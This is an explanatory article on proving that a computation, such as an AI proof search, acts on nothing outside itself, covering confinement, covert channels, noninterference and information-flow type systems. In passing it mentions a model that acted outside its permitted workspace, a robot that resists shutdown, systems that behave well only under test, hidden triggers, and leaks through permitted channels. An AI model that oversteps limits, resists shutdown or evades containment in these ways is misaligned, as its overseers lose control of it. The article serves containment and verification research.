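# Certifying that a computation performs no instrumental action on its environment

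## What would have to be shown

Certifying that a computation performs no instrumental action means giving evidence that the program only works out its answer and does not also act on the world around it because doing so would help. For example, a program running on a rented server might search for a proof of a theorem and return either a proof or a report that it found none. A certificate would have to show that the program passes no information out by other routes, acquires no extra memory or processors, and does not steer what people ask it next. Computer security researchers have worked on parts of this problem since the 1970s. AI safety researchers came to it later, with a focus on trained systems, whose inner workings nobody wrote line by line.

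Running the program does more than produce an answer. The server draws power and gives off heat. The search occupies a processor for some hours, which the company that owns the server measures and bills for. If other customers' programs share the machine, they run a little slower. The search may write files and, if the server has a network connection, send requests to other machines. The answer also has effects, because a mathematician reads it, believes it and uses it to decide which theorem to try next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an actual case of unwanted action, in which a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry acted outside its permitted workspace in another task, and the company paused access to it.

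*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, discusses an agent much like the proof search. The agent interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. The paper argues that such an agent would never encounter an action that meaningfully influences the real world. This argument holds if the agent can affect things only through the theorem prover. This assumption, which we call effect exclusivity, is that every external effect of the system passes through the one verified interface. For a computation on a rented server, effect exclusivity is most of what would have to be shown.

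### Three readings of "it only computes"

The computation here means whatever happens in the memory and on the processors assigned to the program. The environment is everything outside them, including the server's operating system, the program's users (such as the mathematician) and the sources of its future inputs. A channel is any path by which one part of a system can affect what another part observes. Some channels are meant for communication, like the file in which the proof comes back. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a program uses to pass information out. A side channel is an unintended physical or timing trace that reveals something about a computation, whether or not the program does anything to cause this. (AI safety writers often say "side channel" for both.) The trusted base of a guarantee is the hardware, software and assumptions that must be correct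 for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee holds even if anything else fails or misbehaves, so engineers try to keep the trusted base small.

"It only computes" can mean three things. One is that the program has no physical effect, which is false of every program because every computer draws power and takes time.

The claim may instead mean that the program has no influence on a given observer. This can be true, for example, if another customer on the same server would see identical response times whether the search is working on an easy lemma, a hard one or nothing. Security researchers call the formal version of this claim noninterference. It always specifies an observer and what that observer can see, and it leaves open whether the program influences anyone else.

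The remaining reading concerns purpose. An instrumental action, unlike a by-product such as heat, is an effect on the environment that a process brings about because the effect serves the process's result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for telling the two apart. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if he had been sure of the money anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, though he foresaw it, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car was going to be destroyed anyway. Steps toward a goal also count as intended.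 A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it could skip either step if that step's outcome were guaranteed.

An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore refine the test to look for a set of outcomes, all of them necessary, that together would make the other action as good.

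The test handles the easy cases in the proof search well. If the room were going to warm up anyway, the program would have no reason to compute differently, so the heat is a by-product. If the program takes over another customer's memory, it would have had no reason to do so had the same memory been available anyway, so the takeover is instrumental. Other cases are harder because the test depends on how the agent represents the world. A man on his way to murder his uncle who accidentally runs over a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle, did not intend that death. For a trained system, somebody would have to find out how it represents the world. Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. They prove that it agrees with the original if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility, which are strong assumptions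 for a real search program.

Neither of these last two claims implies the other in general. A program can reveal its secrets through its running time without any purpose, and it can acquire memory on a machine that the chosen observer never sees. But a program that influences nothing in its environment cannot be acting on it instrumentally, so a proof of no influence requires no theory of purpose, which is a large part of its appeal. Requiring such a proof also rules out harmless programs, however. Dalrymple and colleagues call a requirement conservative if it is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and one of their examples is requiring that a system have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. Requiring no influence at all is stricter still, and no useful program can satisfy it, because its answer has to reach somebody.

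### The parts of the claim

So the claim has to be split into parts. The part best understood in security research is that the program must not pass information to anyone but its caller. Incoming information needs separate treatment, because a proof search that can read a clock or tell which machine it is on has information its caller did not supply. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the example of a program that prints cheques. If a less trusted user can feed it input through a covert channel, the company pays people it should not, even though no secret has leaked.

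A certificate would also have to show that the program stays within its allotted memory and time, since more of either usually helps a search and a capable enough program would have a use for them. Even if every other route is closed, the program can still influence its environment through its answer, because a reader acts on it. Proposals for "oracle" AI, systems restricted to answering questions, leave that route open by design. Finally, the certificate would have to cover influence on future inputs. If the search runs every day and each answer affects the next day's question, today's answer could make tomorrow's question easier.

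Leaks and resources mostly concern the machine, so a specification can describe them in terms of memory, files and time. To cover whether an answer changes what a mathematician asks next, the specification would also have to describe the mathematician. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, a verifier can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, not the outcomes that follow from the outputs.

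### Lampson's confinement problem

The usual starting point for outward leaks is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer with confidential data and a service, a program owned by someone else that processes the data. The service can harm the customer by doing the job badly or by passing the data to its owner. A bad job shows up in wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Confinement means constraining the service so that it can pass information only to the customer. Lampson wanted this to hold for any program, including a hostile one. A confined program may get stuck trying to escape and stop working, so long as it leaks nothing.

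Most of Lampson's examples involve storage. A service with its own memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can also write a permanent file in the owner's directory, give the owner access to a temporary one, or send an ordinary message to one of the owner's programs. Less obviously, if the system stops two programs from reading and writing a file at the same time, another program can learn something from whether the file is in use. Lampson's storage class includes everything of this kind that the supervisor, the controlling part of the operating system, maintains.

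The bill for the service belongs to a different class, legitimate channels. The service's owner must get a copy, and the amount can encode data, although restricting the bill's format cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson used "covert" only for paths not intended for information transfer at all, such as the service's effect on the speed of the whole system. Later writers also apply the word to many storage channels. Such an unintended channel is noisy and may be very slow, but if the effect is not exactly zero, information theory provides a code that gets the message through.

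Lampson's rules first require that a confined program keep no information from one call to the next. Total isolation, meaning that the program calls no other program, is then enough to confine it. This is impractical because programs constantly call the supervisor, sometimes without an explicit instruction to do so. The rule of transitivity therefore lets a confined program call another program if that program is trusted or also confined. The supervisor must then be trusted, and it deserves that trust only if it blocks every channel that could leak information.

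Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, which means that the caller determines everything the program puts into them. The customer computes the bill from published specifications, and the service may refuse the job, as a supplier may refuse a purchase order. The supervisor makes the program's effect on covert channels match what the caller specified, for instance by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. This can take a lot of computing resources. A customer who will accept some leakage can settle for a limit on the capacity of the covert channels.

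Blocking channels one by one requires a complete list of them, and Lampson wrote that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He took his own examples as complete only for the sake of a plausibility argument. Twenty years later, Gligor distinguished channels that a designer can remove by changing the specification of the trusted software from those that appear, whatever the specification, in any system whose programs share processors, buses or memory. Customers of a rented server often share all three. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, likewise lists timing, the size of outputs, the choice whether to make a call, and the choice among acceptable wordings as channels that remain, and aims only to lower their rate.

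Official practice requires less than Lampson's list. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the covert-channel entry in the US catalogue of security controls for information systems calls for an analysis of potential channels and an estimate of their maximum bandwidth. None of the catalogue's standard baselines includes this entry, not even the one for high-impact systems.

Confinement also covers only part of the claim about the proof search. Lampson's caller receives whatever the program returns, so his rules don't limit influence through the answer, and they do little to limit what the program can learn from its surroundings. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the confinement problem to artificial intelligence and claimed only that a more secure protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligent system.

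### Grades of evidence

Suppose an evaluator runs the proof search on a few thousand theorems, watches the network and the file system, and sees nothing suspicious. This is good evidence about those runs, but it is less clear how much it shows about others. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT for several months, and that users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model and make the trigger cryptographically hard for testers to detect. Instrumental action raises a more specific problem, because a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

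A statistical guarantee extends the result from the tested cases to a stated distribution of cases. The same paper gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, so its failure rate in the same operating domain is probably below one per million miles. Even this estimate is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37% chance of driving its first million without a failure. The domain can also shift, for example if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. A new kind of theorem or a new server might similarly shift the domain of the proof search.

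A proof can cover every input and every behaviour that a model of the system allows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes systems guaranteed to meet their specification from systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a formal guarantee applies only under its assumptions about the system's state, dynamics, uncertainty, constraints and disturbances. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A property proved for n steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90% when ε is one in a million and n is 100,000. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof concise enough for people to read and check). They place ad hoc testing at level 1 and count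 only levels 8 and above as strong.

Where a channel cannot be closed, the evidence may take the form of a number of bits. One common measure starts from an observer who gets a single guess at a secret. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) gives the definitions. Write π(x) for the probability of secret x before the observer sees anything, and C(x, y) for the probability that secret x produces observation y. The best guess succeeds beforehand with probability

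V(π) = maxₓ π(x),

and afterwards with probability

V(π, C) = Σᵧ maxₓ π(x) C(x, y).

Min-entropy leakage compares an observer's chance of guessing a secret in one try before and after seeing the computation's output. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later chance to the earlier one. Shannon's mutual information, an older measure, gives the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret.

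Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can differ widely for the same channel. Suppose the secret is one of 1,024 equally likely values. A channel that always reveals the secret's first binary digit leaks one bit by both measures, and raises the chance of a correct guess from about 0.1% to 0.2%. A channel that reveals the whole secret one time in ten, and otherwise nothing, also has a mutual information of one bit, but it raises the chance of a correct guess to about 10%, and its min-entropy leakage is about 6.7 bits. Anyone who certifies a leak of "at most one bit" therefore has to specify the measure.

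Both figures depend on how likely each secret was to begin with. To remove that dependence, *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) defines the channel's capacity as the largest leakage over all possible starting probabilities. If Lampson's bill can show only 16 different amounts, its min-entropy capacity is provably at most four bits per bill, however the service chooses among them. Analysts can also estimate leakage statistically from trial runs, with tools that *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes, but such an estimate has the weaknesses of any other test.

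A sound bound on the number of bits a program leaks may still fail to bound the harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that Lampson's setting changes once the service and its owner can both reason about what is worth sending. An ordinary program has no tendency to leak the most damaging fact in a record, but a strategic program limited to one bit may use it to reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. On his account, a leakage bound supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the common knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to carry even that fact. The last condition is easy to meet when the harm depends on leaking a long record, but very hard to meet when a yes-or-no answer is enough to cause it.

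## A definition of no influence that can be proved

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. It specifies the result wanted, which is no influence on a given observer. Most earlier formal models of computer security described permissions, meaning who may read or write which file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, points out that a permission model describes one mechanism and gives no guidance where that mechanism falls short, and that designers can interpret "read" and "write" in ways that satisfy the rules but defeat their purpose. Noninterference covers influence through a bill, a file lock or the load on a server as well as through an ordinary message, provided that the description of the system includes them.

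### The machine and the test

Rushby describes a computer as a machine with states, actions and outputs. The function step(s, a) gives the next state when action a happens in state s, and output(s, a) gives the result the action returns. Each action belongs to a domain, dom(a), which may be a user, a program or a group of either. A policy lists which domains may interfere with which others, and every domain may interfere with itself.

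Let α be a sequence of actions, and let test(α, a) be the output of action a after the machine has started in its initial state and carried out α. The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action by a domain that may not interfere with v. The machine is secure for the policy if, for every sequence α and every action a,

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a).

Rushby compares the final action to an experiment whose result could reveal something about α to the domain that performs it. The machine is secure if no such experiment can distinguish the real history from one in which the forbidden domains did nothing.

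For example, suppose the machine has two domains. Box runs the proof search, and World is everyone else on the server. World may interfere with Box, because Box has to receive questions, but Box may not interfere with World. Box has one action, *work*, which adds one to a load counter that starts at zero. World has one action, *read*, which returns the counter. After the history (work, read, work), World's next read returns 2. Purging this history removes both work actions and leaves (read), after which the next read returns 0. The outputs differ, so the machine is not secure.

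If *read* is changed so that it always returns 7, the counter still rises as Box works, but World gets 7 after both the full history and the purged one. A single history was enough to show that the original machine fails the definition, but showing that the repaired machine meets it requires comparing every possible history with its purged version, and there are infinitely many histories.

### From all histories to single steps

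Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, published in 1984, reduces this task to checks on single actions. Whoever writes the proof first decides, for each domain, which states look the same to that domain. The machine is then secure if three conditions hold:

1. Output consistency: if two states look the same to the domain that performs an action, the action returns the same output in both.
2. Step consistency: if two states look the same to a domain, they still look the same to it after the same action happens in both.
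3. Local respect: an action by a domain that may not interfere with v leaves the state looking the same to v.

This works because two copies of the machine that start in the same state, one running the full history and the other the purged history, continue to look the same to World. If the purge kept the next action, both copies perform it, and step consistency keeps them looking the same. If the purge deleted it, only the copy running the full history acts, and local respect ensures that World sees no difference. At the end, output consistency guarantees that World's experiment gives the same result on both.

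In the repaired machine, all states look the same to World, and all three conditions hold. In the original machine, output consistency requires that states with different counters look different to World, so *work* violates local respect. Step consistency rules out a less direct leak. Suppose that World can read only its own notebook, but has another action that copies the counter into it. *Work* never changes the notebook, and reading the notebook returns only its contents, so output consistency and local respect both hold. But two states with the same notebook and different counters look different after World copies the counter, which violates step consistency.

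Rushby also proved that every secure machine has some grouping of its states that satisfies the three conditions. The conditions therefore don't exclude any secure machine, although finding the grouping for a real system can take a lot of work. The noninterference proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, uses conditions of this kind.

The theorem also shows when ordinary memory permissions are enough. Box cannot interfere with World if the machine enforces its permissions and Box may not alter any storage location that World may observe. Enforcement means that outputs and newly written values depend only on locations the acting domain may observe, and that actions change only locations the acting domain may alter. The permission tables must count as storage too. Rushby notes that the best-known permission model, by Bell and La Padula, left them out, and that two of its published rules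 allowed leaks as a result.

Testing from outside cannot replace such a proof. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) studied how websites use their visitors' data, a setting where the analyst can send inputs and see outputs but cannot read the code or reset the system. They proved that if such a system has at least two possible secret inputs and two possible public outputs, any method that ever declares it free of interference is unsound, because a different system could behave identically throughout the test and still leak on inputs the analyst never tried. Their statistical method can find interference, with a stated degree of confidence, but cannot show that there is none.

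### A box with a gate

The proof has to reach somebody, so a realistic policy has a third domain, Gate, which might be a program that checks the proof and passes it on. Box may interfere with Gate, and Gate with World, but Box may not interfere with World directly, which makes the policy intransitive. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts network messages. The body of a message must go through an encryption unit, while the header, which network switches need to read, goes through a bypass. Nothing may pass from the plaintext side to the network by any other route.

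The definition given so far cannot express this policy. Purging deletes all of Box's actions, including the work that produced the proof. Gate then has nothing to release, so World's output changes and the machine fails the definition. Haigh and Young's repair, which Rushby adopted, keeps a Box action if a chain of permitted steps leads from it to World later in the history. In the history (work, release, work), where *release* is Gate's action, World's next output may depend on the first work action but not the second. Step consistency is weakened to match. What World sees after an action may now depend on what either World or the acting domain could see before it, so Gate can show World something new.

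Getting this definition right took several attempts. Goguen and Meseguer's original method for intransitive policies was incorrect, as they recognised two years later. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was either false or of very narrow use, and checked his own version with a mechanical proof checker. This verified the theorem but did not show that the definition was the right one. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) ranks five definitions by strictness, and the one Rushby used is the weakest.

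The difference shows up when two boxes each have their own gate to World, and both boxes act before either gate releases. Rushby's definition allows World's observations to depend on which box acted first, although neither gate was permitted any information about the other's box. TA-security, one of the stricter definitions, records the information each domain was permitted to have when it acted. The record is the same whichever box acted first, so World's observations must be the same too. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) shows that this definition also reduces to checks on single steps.

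None of these definitions limits what Gate may release. Rushby notes in a footnote about the encryption device that specifying what its permitted components must do is a separate problem. A gate that forwards Box's entire memory satisfies the policy. So does a gate that checks every proof but lets Box choose among thousands of valid proofs and encode a message in its choice. Van der Meyden's strictest new definition allows a gate to pass on only what it has observed, but the gate may still pass on everything it has observed.

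### Why one run is never enough

World reading a 2 on the load counter reveals a leak only because World would have read 0 if Box had been idle. Noninterference therefore can't be checked one run at a time, unlike a rule such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce.

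For a deterministic program, two runs are enough to expose a violation. A verifier can therefore join two copies of the program, with separate variables, into one larger program and prove that if World's inputs are the same in both copies, World's outputs are too. This is an ordinary property of the larger program, so standard verification methods apply. Clarkson and Schneider generalised the method to k copies, for a class of requirements whose violations always show up in at most k runs.

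Chance complicates the comparison. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) gives an example in which a secret user does one of two things, and a public observer then sees one of two events. Either event can follow either action, so the observer learns nothing about what the user did. But two of the four possible runs can show the observer different events, so the system fails the plain comparison. A proof search that makes random choices would raise the same problem.

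Generalized noninterference is a weaker requirement that allows for this. For any two possible runs, there must be a third that combines what World saw in one with Box's inputs in the other. Whatever World sees is then compatible with anything Box might have done. This requirement is harder to prove because one must show that a suitable third run exists, rather than that no bad pair exists. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) notes that no fixed number of copies is enough.

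An observation can also be compatible with every secret and still make one far more likely than the others. *Security Models and Information Flow* (McLean, 1990) describes a system that prints either the secret user's previous input or a random string. The system satisfies generalized noninterference, because any output could have been random, but it is clearly not secure. Probabilistic noninterference rules out such a system by requiring that the probabilities of World's outputs, not just which outputs are possible, stay the same whatever Box does.

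Open choices in a specification cause a further problem. Clarkson and Schneider consider a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or a secret bit, without saying how it chooses. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the specification is secure in the possibilistic sense. A programmer may then build a system that always outputs the secret bit. This system leaks the secret, but by the usual standard it is a correct implementation because it does only what the specification allows. Ryan observes in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* that security properties tend not to survive the step-by-step development that works well for other requirements. Something similar could happen on a server if the model left the order of jobs open and the real scheduler based the order on how busy Box was.

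One solution is observational determinism, which requires World's starting information to determine everything World sees. Implementation preserves this property, because removing possible runs cannot make the remaining ones differ. However, the property also rules out harmless randomness wherever World can see it.

### A bound in place of zero

Few working systems achieve zero influence. McLean considered noninterference too strong for most of them, because operators accept that secret activity affects messages about available storage or the status of devices. The load counter is one such message. Removing the effect of secret activity on these messages can slow a system more than its users will accept, so operators may allow the effect and monitor it.

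Quantitative information flow sets a limit in bits instead of requiring zero flow. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* proves that a deterministic machine's min-entropy capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different output sequences World could see when it follows the strategy that makes this number largest. If only one sequence is possible, the capacity is zero.

Suppose that World can see at every step whether Box is working. After n steps it could have seen any of 2ⁿ sequences, so the capacity is n bits. If instead World can see only a warning light, which Box can turn on once and never turn off, there are n + 1 possible sequences and the capacity is log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 20 bits after a million steps. The same paper proves that for every deterministic machine with finitely many states, the capacity grows either linearly or no faster than logarithmically,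 and that an efficient algorithm can determine which. It calls the logarithmic case "safe" and the linear case "dangerous".

If the capacity is k bits, seeing the outputs multiplies World's best expected payoff by at most 2ᵏ, whatever World is trying to guess and for any payoff between 0 and 1. This bound is reassuring when the capacity is a fraction of a bit, but much less so at 20 bits, where the factor is about a million. Schroeder de Witt's objection also applies, since 20 bits are more than enough to answer one damaging yes-or-no question.

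Average leakage can be far lower than capacity. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) analyzes a login program that tells a user only whether a guessed password is right. With a random 64-bit password, one guess leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. The capacity is one bit, because the guesser might already know enough about the password to have an even chance of being right.

Shannon's measure and min-entropy leakage can also rank two programs in opposite orders. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, works through an example by Geoffrey Smith, applied here to a random 64-bit secret. One program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. Another always prints the last nine bits. The first program leaks slightly less than the second by Shannon's measure (about 8.2 bits versus 9) but far more by min-entropy leakage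 (61 bits versus 9).

Proofs of such bounds also take more work than proofs of zero leakage. Refuting the claim that World can see at most 16 different outputs takes 17 runs, and refuting a looser bound takes more. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) notes that no single number of runs is enough for quantitative information flow in general.

### Correlation and cause

The main difficulty McLean raises concerns definitions based on statistical dependence. A system might keep a secret audit file of everything its public users write. It writes each item to the audit file first and to the public file a moment later, so that a crash cannot destroy the record. Anyone who can read the audit file can then predict what the public file will contain next, so the system fails a definition that requires the public file to be independent of earlier secret values. But no secret has leaked, since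 the public user supplied the item and caused both entries. McLean concluded that a breach requires causal influence as well as statistical dependence.

McLean proposed a model that takes into account everything the public objects have contained in the past. This arguably handles the audit file, because the user's item was already public before the audit entry appeared. He left open whether the model handles more elaborate cases.

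The purge comparison avoids the problem differently. Like an experiment, it tests what changes when Box's actions are removed, instead of looking for correlations in the system's records. Removing the secret users' actions from the audited system changes nothing that the public user sees. Tschantz and colleagues made the connection to causation exact, using Judea Pearl's definition of causal effect. They proved that a system has probabilistic interference if and only if changing the secret inputs, with the public inputs held fixed, has a causal effect on the public outputs.

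But this comparison protects only secrets that enter the system as input. McLean's example is a program that turns a public seed into a secret cryptographic key. It has no secret input to remove, so it would pass the test even if it published every key. McLean's remedy is to treat the program itself as an input. This matters for the proof search because the theorem comes from World, while everything else Box does comes from its program. In the load-counter machine, each step of the program is already an action by Box, so the purge removes it. A model that built the search program into the machine and counted only the theorem as input could miss the influence that a certificate is supposed to exclude.

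### Influence without regard to purpose

Noninterference also covers only the domains and routes in the model. In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, Google might pass a visitor's data to an advertiser, who then changes its bids, so the visitor sees different advertisements. If the model leaves out this route by holding the advertiser's bids fixed, Google alone could satisfy noninterference even though Google and the advertiser together do not.

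Within the model, the definition does not depend on why an effect occurs. The load counter violates noninterference whether Box is sending a signal or has been given a difficult theorem. In the second case, the effect is a by-product under Ward and colleagues' test, because the search would have run the same way if the counter had been going to rise anyway. So on a channel that the policy forbids, noninterference is stricter than a ban on instrumental action.

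The definition places no limit on what a computation sends through a permitted channel. Suppose that the search finds two valid proofs and returns the one more likely to make the mathematician ask an easier question tomorrow. Both proofs pass through Gate, and the policy allows either. The comparison also keeps World's actions the same in both histories, so it does not test whether a different proof would have led to a different question. Even if it did, it would not show whether the search chose the proof for its effect on the question, which causal tests for purpose try to establish.

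## Type systems that track where information flows

If a program is written in a suitable language, a compiler can automate much of a noninterference proof before the program runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a method in which the programmer labels each variable and the compiler checks whether any statement could move information into a variable whose label does not allow it. One intended application was Lampson's confinement problem.

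The simplest scheme has two labels, H (high, or confidential) and L (low, or public). Information may flow from L to H but not from H to L. In the proof search, H would cover everything Box computes, and L would cover everything World can see. A scheme can have more labels if they form a lattice, which means, among other things, that any two labels have a lowest label at least as high as both. A value computed from several sources gets the lowest label at least as high as all of theirs.

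Denning and Denning proved that their compiler certifies a program only if it is secure, but their proof relied on an informal idea of what counts as a flow. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine recast the Dennings' rules as a type system and proved that every program it accepts satisfies a form of noninterference. Their type system classifies the parts of a program so that a compiler can reject forbidden flows, just as an ordinary type system lets it reject mistakes such as adding a number to a word.

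### Two rules and two rejected programs

An expression such as x + 1 can have label τ only if every variable it reads is labelled τ or lower. A command can have label τ only if every variable it writes to is labelled τ or higher. So an L expression also counts as an H expression, and an H command also counts as an L command, but the reverse is not true in either case.

The two main rules are:

1. Assignment: "x := e" has label τ if the variable x and the expression e both have label τ.
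2. Branching: "if e then c else d" has label τ if the condition e and the commands c and d all have label τ.

Loops follow the same rule as branches. Suppose that *progress* is an H variable that counts the cases the search has ruled out, and *status* is an L variable that World can read. The simplest leak is an explicit flow:

status := progress

The variable *status* is L and a variable's label is fixed, so the assignment rule requires an L expression on the right. But *progress* is H, and an expression's label can only be raised, so no choice of τ works and the compiler rejects the program. It accepts the reverse, "progress := status", because an L expression also counts as H.

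Now suppose that an H variable, *found*, is 1 if the search has found a proof and 0 if it has not:

if found = 1 then status := 1 else status := 0

The assignment rule accepts both assignments because a constant can have any label, yet *status* always ends up equal to *found*. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through the choice of branch. The branching rule rejects it because the condition is H and cannot become L, while both assignments write to an L variable and so cannot count as H commands.

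Implicit flows are the main reason to check a program before it runs. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of work, considers a program that changes a public variable only if a secret has a certain value. When the secret has another value, no assignment happens, so a run-time monitor has nothing to check, but an observer can still learn about the secret from the unchanged variable. The monitor could treat everything after the branch as confidential, but labels would then become stricter until most results were too restricted to use. A compiler can examine both branches and return to the lower label once they end.

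### The soundness theorem

The theorem applies to any program the rules accept, run from two starting memories that agree on every variable labelled τ or lower. If both runs finish, the final memories also agree on those variables. With only the labels H and L, this means that changing the H variables at the start cannot change an L variable at the end.

The proof works through the program's structure. If a loop's condition is L, it reads only L variables, so it has the same value in both runs. If the condition is H, its value may differ between the runs, but the loop's body can write only to H variables, so neither run changes the L variables. The unwinding theorem compares two copies of a machine in much the same way.

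Volpano and colleagues proved this for a very small language. Its values are integers, its expressions have no side effects, and all input and output goes through variables. They could add arrays and procedures fairly easily, but the theorem fails if the language has a random number generator, because two runs from the same memory can then end differently even though nothing has leaked.

The rules also reject some safe programs. If the program with the implicit flow ended with "status := 0", the final value of status would give World no information, but the branching rule would still reject the program.

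### Untrusted data

The same rules can protect integrity, meaning that untrusted data must not affect trusted data. T (trusted) replaces L, and U (untrusted) replaces H. In Gligor's example of a program that prints cheques, the amount would be T and a request from a less trusted user would be U. The assignment rule stops the program from copying the request into the amount, and the branching rule stops it from choosing between two amounts based on the request's contents. In the proof search, a programmer could similarly use T for the variable that holds the memory limit and U for everything Box computes.

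This protects the limit from bad influences, but as Sabelfeld and Myers point out, a program can damage its own data by computing wrongly, without any outside influence. Full integrity therefore requires a proof that the program is correct, which is usually much harder than checking labels.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only if both runs finish. A program could loop forever if *found* is 1 and stop at once if it is 0. The rules would accept this program because it never writes to an L variable, but World could learn *found* by seeing whether the program stops. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a stricter type system that closes this channel by banning loops with H conditions and loops inside H branches. This would severely restrict a proof search, which spends most of its time in loops that depend on its own confidential state.

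The theorem also compares only final values, so it doesn't cover running time. Delays can affect these values when two parts of a program run at once. If both write to *status*, and one first pauses for a time that depends on *found*, the last value written may reveal *found*.

If programs can make random choices, the rules must also cover probability, because of cases like McLean's system, which prints either a secret or a random string. There are type systems that cover termination, timing and probability, and each further restricts the programs it accepts. Even these cover only what their model treats as observable, and Sabelfeld and Myers note that a model may omit power consumption, for example.

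### Letting the answer out

Under the basic rules, the finished proof could never reach the mathematician, because the search computed it from H data. Most useful programs have this problem. A login program, for instance, has to reveal whether a guessed password is right. Languages therefore include declassification, an instruction that lowers the label of a chosen value.

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, give an example in Jif, a version of Java with flow labels. A program releases Alice's data to Bob once a variable shows that he has paid ten dollars. Alice has to trust that variable too, because anyone who could change it could trigger the release. The corresponding requirement, robust declassification, is that an attacker who can influence the system learns no more than one who only watches it.

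Declassification weakens the type system's guarantees. Volpano and colleagues found that their soundness theorem no longer holds if they add an operator that turns untrusted values into trusted ones. They thought it would be quite difficult to say what the analysis then guarantees. Later work recovered some guarantees for special cases. For programs that may only make password-like queries, Sabelfeld and Myers report a proof that no accepted program can leak the secret in time polynomial in the secret's length, except with negligible probability.

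In the proof search, the line that declassifies the proof has the same role as Gate, and like Gate it will release whichever proof the search selects. If no other line declassifies anything, a reviewer at least knows where to look for everything that leaves through the program's variables.

### Pure functions, effects and capabilities

Labels restrict where data goes, and some languages also restrict what a program can do at all. A pure function only computes a result from its arguments, so it cannot write a file, read a clock or send a message. In Haskell, a function that takes a theorem and returns either a proof or a report of failure is pure unless its type marks it as performing input or output. The compiler checks this, although a certifier would have to ban a few deliberate loopholes in the language.

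An effect system generalises the idea by listing in each function's type the effects it may have, such as reading a file or changing shared memory. The compiler works out a large function's list from the lists of its parts. An empty list is about as close as a programming language comes to guaranteeing that a search function only computes, though the function may still run for a very long time, fill its memory or never return.

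A type system can combine types for effects with labels for data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) has a type for computations that obey a flow policy and eventually produce a value of a stated kind. A function that expects such a computation will not accept one that lacks this guarantee.

Capability-safe languages control the external operations directly. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a file, that also gives its holder the right to use it. In most languages, any part of a program can name a file or a network address and ask the operating system for access, but in a capability-safe language, code can use only the capabilities it is given. If the search receives only a theorem and a place to write its answer, it cannot even express a request to the network. Shmatikov lists several ways to make capabilities unforgeable, including special hardware, cryptography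 and the language's own rules about which names a piece of code can use.

Capabilities do not limit what a program sends through an operation it is allowed to use. A search with permission to write to a log can write anything there, including a secret. Sabelfeld and Myers note that in work on capabilities, "confinement" means stopping capabilities from spreading, which is weaker than confinement in Lampson's sense.

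### Is any such check possible?

Computability theory rules out a general test for whether programs cause harm, though not necessarily all certificates that a program takes no instrumental action on its environment. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) derives this limit from the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure Harm could always determine whether a program would harm people. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm if and only if T stops on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

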